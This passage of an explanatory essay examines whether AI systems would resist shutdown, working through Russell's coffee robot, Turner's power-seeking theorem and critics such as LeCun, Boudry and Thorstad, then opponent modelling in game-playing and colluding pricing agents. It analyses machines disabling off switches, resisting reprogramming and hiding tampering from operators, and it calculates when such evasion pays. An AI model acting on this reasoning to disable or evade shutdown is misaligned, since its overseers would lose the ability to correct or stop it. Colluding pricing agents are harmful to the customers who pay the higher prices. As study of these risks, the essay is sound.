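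Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, suggests two safeguards. One sets the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. This works like LeCun's penalty, and somebody still has to define resistance. The other makes goals conditional, so that a machine pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. One way to formalize this is to score the robot only on runs in which nobody switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, and disabling it 0.95¹¹, or 0.569. This removes the incentive to disable the switch without needing a list of forbidden acts. But a robot that has dropped the cup and can't finish would improve its score by getting someone to switch it off, because the failure would no longer count.

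LeCun also wanted to be able to add new terms to the objective whenever bad behaviour appears, as societies do with laws. His example was Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the example proved his own point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, because institutions correct their incentives all the time. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, worried that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and people have less time to correct them. Russell's other example was the fossil-fuel company. He argued that nobody designed it as a threat to humanity, but it pursued profit, anticipated global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against the remedy. A company consists of people, some of whom knew what they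 were doing, so the case is weaker evidence about machines than about what can happen when something powerful pursues a fixed objective.

Correcting an objective also requires the machine to accept the correction. A technician who arrives to reprogram the coffee robot for tea would stop it from delivering coffee, so the calculation about the switch applies to her as well. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals in this way. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that it need not, because an agent that gives up a goal has not neglected the means to any goal it still has. That may be right about rationality, but a machine that ranks its present options by how much coffee they will lead to will still rank accepting the reprogramming low.

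Russell's own remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives and make them uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot treats a press of the switch as a sign that nobody wants the coffee any more. Delivery would then have been worth nothing whenever the switch stops the robot, so disabling the switch gains nothing and wastes a step. This works in the example, but only because the robot now has some information about what the person wants, which it did not need in order to be dangerous.

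*Fetch The Coffee!*, a reply to the exchange posted later in 2019, makes a stronger argument for LeCun's position than LeCun did. It compares a simple device with a cup holder, programmed for every detail of the job, to a general servant that can carry out requests nobody trained it for. To fetch coffee, the servant has to work out whose coffee it is, that it shouldn't go via Timbuktu, that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills and that a photograph of a cup won't do. It would be strange if a servant that understood all this still counted a delivery that killed somebody as a success. A general machine might therefore have some safeguards that nobody had to program.

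A machine that understands people is less likely to misread their requests in bizarre ways. But one commenter replied that a servant sent for coffee isn't trying to fetch coffee. Its goal is some approximation of "satisfy requests", and it could be excellent at fetching coffee while doing something dreadful to pursue that goal, such as breeding creatures that constantly make easy requests. The example is far-fetched, but the distinction between carrying out a request well and having a safe goal is sound. A fraudster understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge to cheat them. Understanding protects people only if the machine's choices depend on what it understands about their wishes, and its ability to answer questions about coffee doesn't show that they do.

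### Weak drives and retaliation

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he suggested, non-social animals such as orangutans would dominate one another. The example of Russell's robot partly supports him. The robot gains only 0.022 by disabling the switch, about a twenty-fifth of what the job is worth to it, and almost any built-in objection would outweigh that gain. But the strength of the drive depends on the job. On a task of 100 steps, without discounting, the robot delivers with probability 0.366 if it leaves the switch and 0.990 if it disables it. Even a weak drive determines behaviour if nothing opposes it, and Russell's robot has no built-in objection. The argument from usefulness wouldn't predict dominance among orangutans either, because an animal that forages alone gains little by ruling its neighbours.

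Zador questioned whether attacking people is the best solution to any problem. He argued that a robot that isn't omnipotent would risk retaliation, or might meet protector robots that people have built to stop it. An omnipotent robot could choose from endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural choice.

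Suppose the example also includes retaliation, so that people notice the disabled switch with some probability and then stop the robot for good. Leaving the switch alone becomes the robot's better choice when that probability is above about 0.038 with a discount factor of 0.95, or about 0.086 without discounting. People who check their switches now and then can therefore deter this robot. But by the same calculation, the robot does better to disable the switch if it can do so in a way people are unlikely to notice, and deterrence lasts only as long as people can still stop the robot afterwards. Zador has a good case against killing as a typical solution, but his force field still results in a machine that nobody can switch off, which Russell pointed out was one of the outcomes he wanted to prevent.

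LeCun also proposed building a second machine to neutralise the first, arguing that a specialised system with similar computing resources always beats a general one. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that such defensive machines would have weapons and could also have faulty objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems only. In making this proposal, LeCun accepted that the first machine might need restraining even if no one had given it a wish to dominate.

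### Why chess computers don't resist

Boudry thinks the argument takes the word "goal" too literally. In his essay he observes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, although it can't win the game once it is off. A chess engine's goal covers one game, or even one move, and is a clear example of the narrow goals he contrasts with the lasting drives of animals.

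The observation about chess engines is correct, and it shows that a goal by itself isn't enough. The engine's information covers the pieces and the squares, and none of its moves affects the plug. To come into conflict over an off switch, a machine needs three things:

- a goal whose achievement depends on its continuing to run;
- information connecting the switch with that outcome;
- an action that affects the switch.

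A chess engine has a goal, but it lacks knowledge of its surroundings and a way to act on them, neither of which involves rivalry. Russell's robot has all three because Russell gave them to it. An agent with a long task and permission to change the settings of the server it runs on might also have all three.

The coffee robot doesn't need a lifelong goal either. Its goal lasts ten steps. Conflict requires only that the goal last past the moment when somebody might interrupt the robot, and people give machines such goals whenever they assign a job that takes all afternoon. Boudry makes a stronger point when he says that designers can limit what a machine's goal covers. He also interprets the shutdown tests that researchers have run on real models as role-play, but that interpretation concerns those models and doesn't affect the argument about the coffee robot.

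### Too many obstacles to list

Francis Heylighen accepts that power and resources would be useful to a machine with a single overriding goal, but denies that any machine could work out how to get them. He appeals to the frame problem, which in classical AI is the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter to a decision. Even chess, which is far simpler than the real world, has too many sequences to examine. A player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

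If the controller of a paperclip factory set out to eliminate every obstacle, it would have to find the best countermeasure for each one. Heylighen's list of obstacles includes hurricanes, termites, nesting birds, sunspots, software bugs and every living person. The countermeasures also interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but allows rust, and replacing metal with concrete leads to concrete rot. Heylighen concludes that no one, however intelligent, could ever complete the task.

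Heylighen's conclusion is right about eliminating all obstacles, but a machine can act against people by removing just one. The coffee robot only has to compare two options, which takes two multiplications. Chess is also a poor example for Heylighen, because programs beat every grandmaster without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. They estimate which lines are promising and ignore the rest, and they can win this way without finding the perfect move.

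Heylighen argues that language models avoid the frame problem by going straight to the most plausible next steps, and that they learn what is plausible from human writing, which carries human values with it. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would therefore never suggest feeding it human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that plausible. The argument is convincing for that example, but much conflict between a machine and its operators would involve ordinary steps. People tape over smoke alarms that keep interrupting the cooking, or switch off software updates before a deadline and keep quiet about it. Human writing is full of such shortcuts, so a filter that allows whatever people commonly do would allow these too.

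Heylighen also argues that a useful system can't have one rigid goal that governs everything it does. People have many values that conflict and restrain one another, and he thinks intelligent machines will have to be similar. If so, the coffee robot is a poor model of them. Like Boudry, he makes an exception for AI agents that copy themselves, which might compete with people for electricity.

### A theorem about power

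Russell's robot has one particular goal, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about most goals. In 2019 Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and his colleagues set out to prove a version of it for Markov decision processes. Turner and colleagues first needed a definition of power, and took it to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Each reward function, meaning each way of assigning rewards to states, stands for one possible goal. The power of a state is the average, over many reward functions, of the best result an agent could get from there:

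POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* can expect under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently switched off stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 on average. A robot that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4, so a robot with more options has more power to get reward.

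The next step in the argument is that most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose a robot is at a fork where one path leads to "off" and the other leads to two rooms, and it can stay in either room. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three end states in six ways. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the state worth 3. In four of the six cases that state is a room, so the robot avoids shutdown.

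Turner and colleagues generalise this by swapping rewards. In any assignment under which "off" is the best place to end up, exchanging its reward with that of the first room gives an assignment under which the first room is best. Different starting assignments always give different results, so at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown, and the second room adds more. Their main theorem extends the argument to any two sets of long-run outcomes where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. In a version of Pac-Man with the usual movements but arbitrary rewards, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, although very few resemble the real score.

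None of this involves a human motive. The tendency comes from the shape of the environment, where shutdown is one outcome and staying on leaves many. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. The theorem rests on strong assumptions, however:

- The environment has a finite number of states and suitable symmetries.
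- The agent can see which state it is in, and its behaviour is optimal. The authors admit that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal.
- The agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future, without discounting. Another of their results covers every discount rate, but its symmetry conditions are harder to satisfy.
- "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones.

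The coffee robot's behavior depends heavily on the discounting assumption, since it leaves the switch alone when the discount factor is 0.90. The authors also say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking by one agent disempowers others, and conflict with people depends on that. For example, a robot that keeps three rooms open takes nothing from anyone if nobody else wants the rooms.

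The theorem isn't true simply by definition, because seeking power is sometimes a bad idea. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. This can happen if a short path leads to two rooms and a longer path leads to those two and a third. The longer path offers more options, but it is worth taking only when the third room is the best of the three, because the short path reaches the other two sooner.

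### What is useful to have and what is worth pursuing

Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than he thinks the money is worth and would probably fail. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would delay the delivery.

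To find out what an arbitrary agent would pursue, Gallow draws its desires at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome. For any two actions, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Faced with a single choice between leaving a switch and disabling it, it would disable the switch half the time. When there are three or more options, some become likelier than others, and he finds three biases:

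- towards actions that leave less to chance;
- towards preserving one's present desires;
- towards actions that allow more choices later.

He measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its possible outcomes, adding them and taking the square root. An action with one certain outcome scores 1, and one with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71. If the probabilities he assigns to desires follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose the action with the higher score.

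Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. His result differs from the theorem partly because he lets the agent care about everything that happens, including how it reaches an outcome. The pi-calculating agent might object to interrupting its calculations to rearrange humanity's atoms. In the fork example, the robot's reward depends only on where it ends up. Gallow's description is closer to the real world, where any two courses of action differ in countless ways that an agent could care about. But desires drawn evenly from all possible desires are a strange guide to machines that people train to finish tasks. An agent given a deadline is far more likely than a random one to rank its options by whether the work gets done, and for an agent that does so, shutdown is nearly always bad.

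David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates three claims that defenders of convergence tend to run together. In the terms of Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they are:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
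- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people who want some money don't want to rule the world. He therefore thinks an argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would care almost nothing about what they destroy, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows this. Small errors in a machine's goals are not enough. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned in the sense that its goal isn't quite what people want, but nobody would notice.

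Thorstad's distinction shows the limit of the coffee example. The robot interferes with its switch because it gives no weight to the person's decision. If it had enough of the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, it would leave the switch alone. So the example shows that a goal can bring a machine into conflict with people when the machine has the relevant knowledge and means and nothing in its objective counts against the conflict. It doesn't show how often builders will produce such machines, or how far one would go.

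Thorstad agrees that training can go wrong. One program, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he says these were simple systems, and language models understand instructions far better. He told the model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

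That answer is good evidence that the model can identify what its instructions leave out, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do several hours into a job, when the obstacle is an operator who can switch it off and the action available to it is much less shocking than giving people cancer.

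## How much understanding of an opponent a conflict requires

The coffee robot came into conflict with a person whom it represented only as a 0.01 chance of shutdown. That was enough because she pressed the switch at a fixed rate, whatever the robot did. Real people respond to what a machine does. An operator who finds her off switch disabled may unplug the machine, and she will probably check the switch more often afterwards. A machine that acts against people who fight back may therefore need to understand them better than the robot did.

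### Five degrees of understanding

A goalkeeper facing a penalty can use more or less information about the striker:

1. Fixed response. The ball flies at his face and he throws up his hands. Natural selection built this reflex, and it contains nothing about the striker.
2. Opponent as environment. He has learned that he saves more shots if he waits a moment before diving. He treats shots as he would treat gusts of wind.
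3. Prediction. He knows that this striker shoots to the left seven times in ten, so he dives left.
4. Ascribed goals and beliefs. He sees her glance at his bandaged knee, works out that she thinks he can't dive to that side, and expects her to aim there.
5. Beliefs about beliefs. He suspects she has realised that he expects a shot to that side, so he dives the other way.

These degrees describe what information a system uses, and a system can use very little and still win. Even the reflex depends on a kind of prediction, since raising the hands helps only if something is about to hit the face. *From Artificial Life to Semiotic Agent Models*, a review of research on simulated agents, calls this an implicit internal model. A hard-wired rule triggers an action that suits what usually happens next, but the agent has no representation of what will happen.

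Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, use a result that explains why treating an opponent as part of the environment can work. Suppose she follows a fixed strategy π, which gives the probability π(*b* | *s*) that she does *b* in state *s*. The chance that the agent's action *a* leads from *s* to a new state *s′* is then

T′(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) × π(*b* | *s*)

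where T is the chance of that result given both players' actions, and the sum covers everything she might do. Her actions don't appear on the left-hand side. If a porter blocks a corridor three times in ten, a delivery robot has the same problem as if a door jammed three times in ten, and it can learn the best route by trial and error in either case. This works even if the porter reacts to the robot, as long as he reacts by a fixed rule and the state includes whatever he reacts to. It breaks down when the porter learns.

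### Reading behaviour and reading minds

It is hard to tell from outside whether an animal predicts behaviour or ascribes mental states, and chimpanzee researchers have argued about this for decades. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) describes an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. An experimenter hid the food behind a barrier where the low-ranking animal could always see it, while the dominant animal watched the hiding on only some trials. Low-ranking animals went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen where it was, as if they knew what their rival knew.

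Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in *Chimpanzee minds: suspiciously human?* (2003) that the chimpanzees could have followed a simpler rule based only on bodies and positions, such as avoiding food that a dominant chimpanzee was facing when someone put it down. A chimpanzee can learn what a rival has seen only by noticing where the rival was facing, so a critic can always explain its choice by the rival's direction alone. More experiments of the same kind don't settle the question, because each one gives the animal some visible cue.

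Povinelli and Vonk favoured a test that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes had suggested. A chimpanzee first wears two pairs of goggles of different colours, one see-through and one opaque. It then meets two people, one wearing each pair, and can beg from either. It has never watched anyone wearing these goggles, so it has no rule about how people behave in them. If it begs from the person who can see, it has probably used its own experience of seeing to work out what she sees.

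In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019), some apes learned from close up that a barrier was see-through and others that it was opaque, although it looked the same from a distance. They then watched a film in which someone stood behind the barrier while an object moved. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look towards the place where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. This is better evidence that apes understand false beliefs than Call and Tomasello had in 2008, when they found no sign of this in chimpanzees.

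The problem affects research on people too. In one task, people respond faster when a cartoon figure has the same view as they do, and psychologists took this as evidence that people automatically adopt the figure's perspective. But Gurney cites an experiment in which replacing the figure with an arrow produced the same effect. People apparently just look in the direction the figure or arrow points. Heyes calls this submentalizing, meaning that a general process such as attention produces the results one would expect from reasoning about minds.

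Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, holds that a machine with a theory of mind should be able to explain why people act as well as predict what they will do. A program that predicts a pedestrian's path by matching it to earlier paths can't explain why she is walking there. Cuzzolin expects explanation to be most useful in rare situations, where there are few earlier cases to match. For example, a pedestrian who has dropped her keys in the road will turn back, and a system that takes into account that she wants them can predict this even without data on similar cases. In common situations the two methods can give the same prediction, so a machine can outwit someone there by matching patterns alone.

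### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose a robot is the matcher and shows heads with probability *p*, while its opponent shows heads with probability *q*. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the robot's average winnings per round are

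(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

If the robot shows heads half the time, the first bracket is zero and the robot breaks even on average against anyone. It needs no information about its opponent, and she can't change the result however clever she is or however long she has studied the robot. But the strategy also wins nothing on average from a careless opponent. If she shows heads 70 per cent of the time, a robot that has noticed can win an average of 0.4 a round by always showing heads.

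To notice, it has to watch her for a while. She will show heads about 14 times in 20 rounds, but an evenly balanced player does so at least 14 times in about 6 per cent of such runs. Using the prediction is also risky, because a robot that always shows heads loses every round if she switches to tails. A robot that foresees the switch should show tails, but if she never thought of switching, it loses money to a careless player:

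| Robot's strategy | What it assumes | Against heads 70% of the time | Against tails every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heads half the time | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| always heads | she favours heads | +0.4 | −1 |
| always tails | she expects heads and avoids it | −0.4 | +1 |

Zhu and colleagues arrange such reasoning in levels. A level-0 player follows a simple rule or plays at random, and a player at each higher level chooses the best reply to players at lower levels. In their model, the levels in a population follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula that depends only on the average level, λ. The agent starts with two numbers, *a* and *b*, whose ratio is its first estimate of λ. After watching *m* rounds and assigning a level to each, it revises the estimate to

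λ′ = (*a* + sum of the observed levels) / (*b* + *m*).

An agent that starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 expects an average level of 1.5. If it sees play at levels 0, 1, 0 and 1, its estimate falls to about 0.83, and it prepares for a less cunning opponent. Zhu and colleagues leave experiments for later work.

### Machines with a handful of states

A finite-state machine is about the simplest program that can respond to an opponent. It has a few internal states, each with a fixed action, and a table that determines the next state from the opponent's last move. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram had such machines play matching pennies against each other. The best of the 22 distinct two-state machines won about 0.151 a round on average against the whole set, and the best three-state machine won 0.593 a round against the same opponents.

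Wolfram then evolved larger machines by making random changes and keeping those that didn't lower the score. After an opening phase, one ten-state machine won every round against all 22 two-state machines. Different opponents lead it into different groups of states, each suited to the opponent that leads there, so its current state carries some information about which opponent it is playing. The state is therefore a crude model of the opponent, though nobody designed it to be one. The machine's average score fell to 0.603 against the 956 distinct three-state machines, because it had no suitable group of states for some of them.

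Miller, Butts and Rode (2002), in *Communication and cooperation*, evolved a population of 50 machines, each with four states, to play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Each machine scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Every machine played every other once per generation. Before choosing, the two machines exchanged symbols that had no built-in meaning, and each could send a special symbol to show that it had made its choice without revealing it. After each generation, the software repeatedly drew two machines at random, copied the one with the better average score and mutated half of the copies.

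The machines usually defected against each other. Miller and colleagues counted an outbreak of cooperation whenever at least 10 per cent of games ended with both machines cooperating, which happened 1.6 per cent of the time. Outbreaks occurred about 3.5 times per thousand generations and lasted 4.5 generations on average. In a longer run of 50,000 generations, they were typically about 155 generations apart. The researchers attribute the rise and fall of each outbreak to strategies that build on communication and then exploit it.

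Two machines, each with only two states, illustrate the rules. The first sends a 1, receives a 2, chooses to cooperate and announces that it has chosen. The second keeps sending 2 until this announcement arrives, and then defects. The second scores 5 and the first scores nothing, though neither has any information about the other beyond the symbols they exchange.

Gurney cites Miller's later book on finite-state machines, *Ex Machina* (2022), to argue that anyone who thinks conflict requires a theory of mind must either credit these machines with one or give up the claim. Giving up the claim is much easier to accept. The publisher's announcement, SFI Press' *New Book*, quotes Miller's finding that systems fall into asocial outcomes when agents can process very little information or interact very little. Cooperation needed more processing. *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors* reports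 a similar effect from mistakes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As errors became more likely, the evolved machines became simpler, returned cooperation less and tolerated defection less. All of these games reward players for exploiting others, however, so they can show how little an agent needs for conflict but not how often conflict would arise elsewhere.

### Programs that set prices

Pricing programs provide a case in which the people who lose are real customers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces research on them to a study by Calvano and colleagues (2020), which used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of numbers, Q(*s*, *p*), each estimating the long-run profit from charging price *p* in situation *s*. In the study, the situation was the set of prices that all the firms had charged in the period before.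 After each period, the program adjusts one entry:

Q(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *p*) + α [profit + γ × max Q(*s′*, *p′*)]

Here α is the speed of learning, γ discounts later profits, and the last term is the best estimate in the table for the new situation *s′*. The situation includes the rival's price, but the table contains nothing about the rival's aims.

Suppose two filling stations have the payoffs of Miller's machines. Each earns 3 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one, and a station that undercuts the other earns 5 while the other earns nothing. If the rival's program responds to any cut with three days of low prices, undercutting earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 over four days, while keeping the price high earns 12. A program that tries both often enough will record a higher value in its table for keeping the price high. It only needs to record that less profit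 follows a cut, not that the rival lowered its price in response.

Calvano and colleagues found that pairs of pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, the price firms reach when they compete for each other's customers. The programs typically gained 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have earned. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then raised their prices again over several periods. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they had no way to communicate. A table of the profit to expect from each price, given recent prices, is enough to support retaliation as well as restraint. The customers, who pay the higher prices, enter the calculation only through the profit that each price brings in.

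Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods in one study to learn to keep prices high, which made some economists doubt that this behaviour mattered outside the laboratory. Language models start with knowledge from their training rather than an empty table. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small, harmless-looking changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. They also found that concern about a price war was one cause of the high prices. An agent that avoids a price cut because its rival would respond to it is predicting the rival's behaviour, and a Q-learning program's table contains no such prediction.

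In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents sold several goods and chose how much of each to supply, with total supply setting the price. The agents divided up the market, which leaves each seller with less competition in the goods it concentrates on, so buyers again pay higher prices.

### Programs that bluff

A poker player can work out how often to bluff without reading her opponent. Suppose there is 1 in the pot and she bets 1 more. Her opponent has to pay 1 for a chance to win 2. If she is bluffing in a fraction *x* of such bets, a call earns him 2*x* − (1 − *x*) on average, or 3*x* − 1. When she bluffs in one bet out of three, he gains nothing on average whether he calls or folds, so insight into her character will not help him.

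*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player poker. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play. During a hand, it calculates what it would do with every set of cards it might hold, so that its bets reveal little about the cards it has. It played 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals, five at a time, and won about five big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

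Pluribus did not adjust its poker play to the habits of the people at the table. When it searched ahead, it assumed that each opponent might continue with Pluribus's own precomputed strategy or with one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. These predictions of behaviour were the same for every opponent. A strategy that ignores the opponent can only break even in matching pennies, but it can win at poker because many mistakes, such as calling too often with weak cards, lose money against a sound strategy even if nobody notices them. Pluribus won without the theoretical guarantee against losing, which holds only for two players whose gains and losses cancel out.

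Stratego is harder in one respect, because players don't see the ranks of each other's pieces. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible states of the game at 10⁵³⁵. The survey describes how the program DeepNash learned it with a method based on evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In matching pennies, this process on its own cycles. If one player starts to favor heads, the other does too, the first moves to tails, and so on. DeepNash's training method penalizes moving too far from a reference strategy, lets play settle, takes the result as the new reference and repeats.

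*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and reached its all-time top three. In one game, DeepNash chased a strong enemy piece with a Scout, a weak piece, as though the Scout were the strongest on the board. The human player sent out his Spy, the only piece that can beat the strongest by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. DeepNash's training had strengthened moves of this kind because they tended to win, and the program had not built up a picture of this particular opponent.

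A more recent program succeeded with an even simpler method. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for an online war game in which players move armies around a map they can only partly see. The network learned by playing against itself, with rewards based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

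A program that practises against itself does have a model of its opponent in one sense, since it learns to answer the moves it would make itself. Cuzzolin recommends something similar for a machine theory of mind, in which the agent would use its own thinking to simulate others when it has no evidence about them. Self-play works well if a sound answer to oneself is also a sound answer to everyone else, as it usually is in a two-player contest. It also takes a great deal of practice. The simulator for Generals.io runs at more than 40 million frames per second on a single processor, but nobody has such a simulator for a hospital or a government department. People who oppose a machine there can also do things that no rule book lists, such as calling the police.

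### A program that infers plans

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. Self-play works badly here because a program that has negotiated only with itself may settle on conventions that no human shares, and then fail to find allies. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta therefore built Cicero to work out what the human players were planning (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, 2022).

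Cicero predicts each player's next moves from the board and the messages so far. It then revises these predictions to account for which moves would benefit each player, and chooses its own moves based on the revised predictions. A language model writes messages that fit the moves Cicero plans to make and those it is seeking from the recipient. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

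Cicero attributes goals and plans to people, so it uses more information than Pluribus or DeepNash, but it keeps no explicit record of what another player believes. The designs differ because Pluribus only has to take people's chips, whereas Cicero has to persuade them to move their armies. A machine that needed a manager's approval or a colleague's password would face a problem more like Cicero's.

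### When deeper reasoning pays

Reasoning about other minds takes computing time and can mislead. Gurney cites a study by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) in which agents negotiated. Agents that reasoned about what others thought they were thinking did better when the negotiation was unpredictable but worse in simpler settings. Gurney attributes the disadvantage to the resources this reasoning uses and to the risk that an agent stops at the wrong level and reaches a false conclusion, like the matching-pennies player who shows tails to outwit somebody who has no plan.

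Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a similar pattern in cooperation. In their simplest game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, but either player can opt out of a round and score 0. Each Alice has a private code, one of the 24 ways to pair the four numbers with the four letters. Bob learns the true number after each of the 16 rounds, so he can work out her code.

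Ni and colleagues compared two ways of training Bob. One produced a single policy for all partners. The other trained several specialised policies and used a separate network to choose among them by inferring a partner's intentions from her actions. The two did about equally well with a small set of training partners. As the set grew, the single policy became a compromise that suited no partner very well, and the method that inferred intentions did better. A machine in conflict with many different people it had never met would face the same difficulty, although the experiment involved no conflict.

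Gurney's own model, from June 2026, sets out when an agent in a conflict should reason about its opponent's mind. It takes four inputs: how complex the conflict is, how much the two sides' information differs, whether the conflict has an exact solution, and how sophisticated the agent is. From these it derives three pressures towards reasoning about minds:

- the sides have different information (IA);
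- the agent can't work out a solution by analysis, so its accessible tractability (AT) is low;
- the agent thinks itself much more or much less sophisticated than its opponent, so that the ratio of its own level to hers (RS) is far from 1.

The agent starts to reason about her mind when

λ₁ IA + λ₂ (1 − AT) + λ₃ |RS − 1| > θ.

Gurney leaves the values of the weights λ and the threshold θ for later work. Suppose they all equal 1. For the coffee robot, both sides know nearly everything that matters and the solution takes two multiplications, so plausible values are IA = 0.1, AT = 0.95 and RS = 1. The sum is 0.15, which is below the threshold, so the robot should not reason about the person's mind. For an agent haggling with a seller who hides her lowest price, IA = 0.8, AT = 0.3 and RS = 1.4 give 1.9, so the agent should reason about the seller's mind. A second test then determines whether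 the agent trusts its conclusion about her, based on how clear the signals from her behaviour are and how complex the conflict is, with more complexity lowering trust.

The formula doesn't quite match the theory. Gurney says that reasoning about minds isn't useful when both sides have the same information, but in the formula a large gap in sophistication can push the sum over the threshold even if IA is zero. Gurney acknowledges this and suggests that multiplying by IA would be more exact than adding it, but prefers to add it until there is evidence. Nobody has yet tested or simulated the model.

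In Gurney's model, the goal is also accuracy about the opponent rather than victory. Gurney chose this goal because behaviour is a poor guide to understanding, as when someone knows the best move but is too angry to make it. But people on the other side of a conflict care about whether the machine wins, and the programs for poker and Stratego won with little accurate understanding of any particular opponent. Judging by the conditions that favour deeper reasoning, a machine without it would still do worst against people who hide information, change their methods and give it little chance to practise.

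### Whether deception needs a concept of belief

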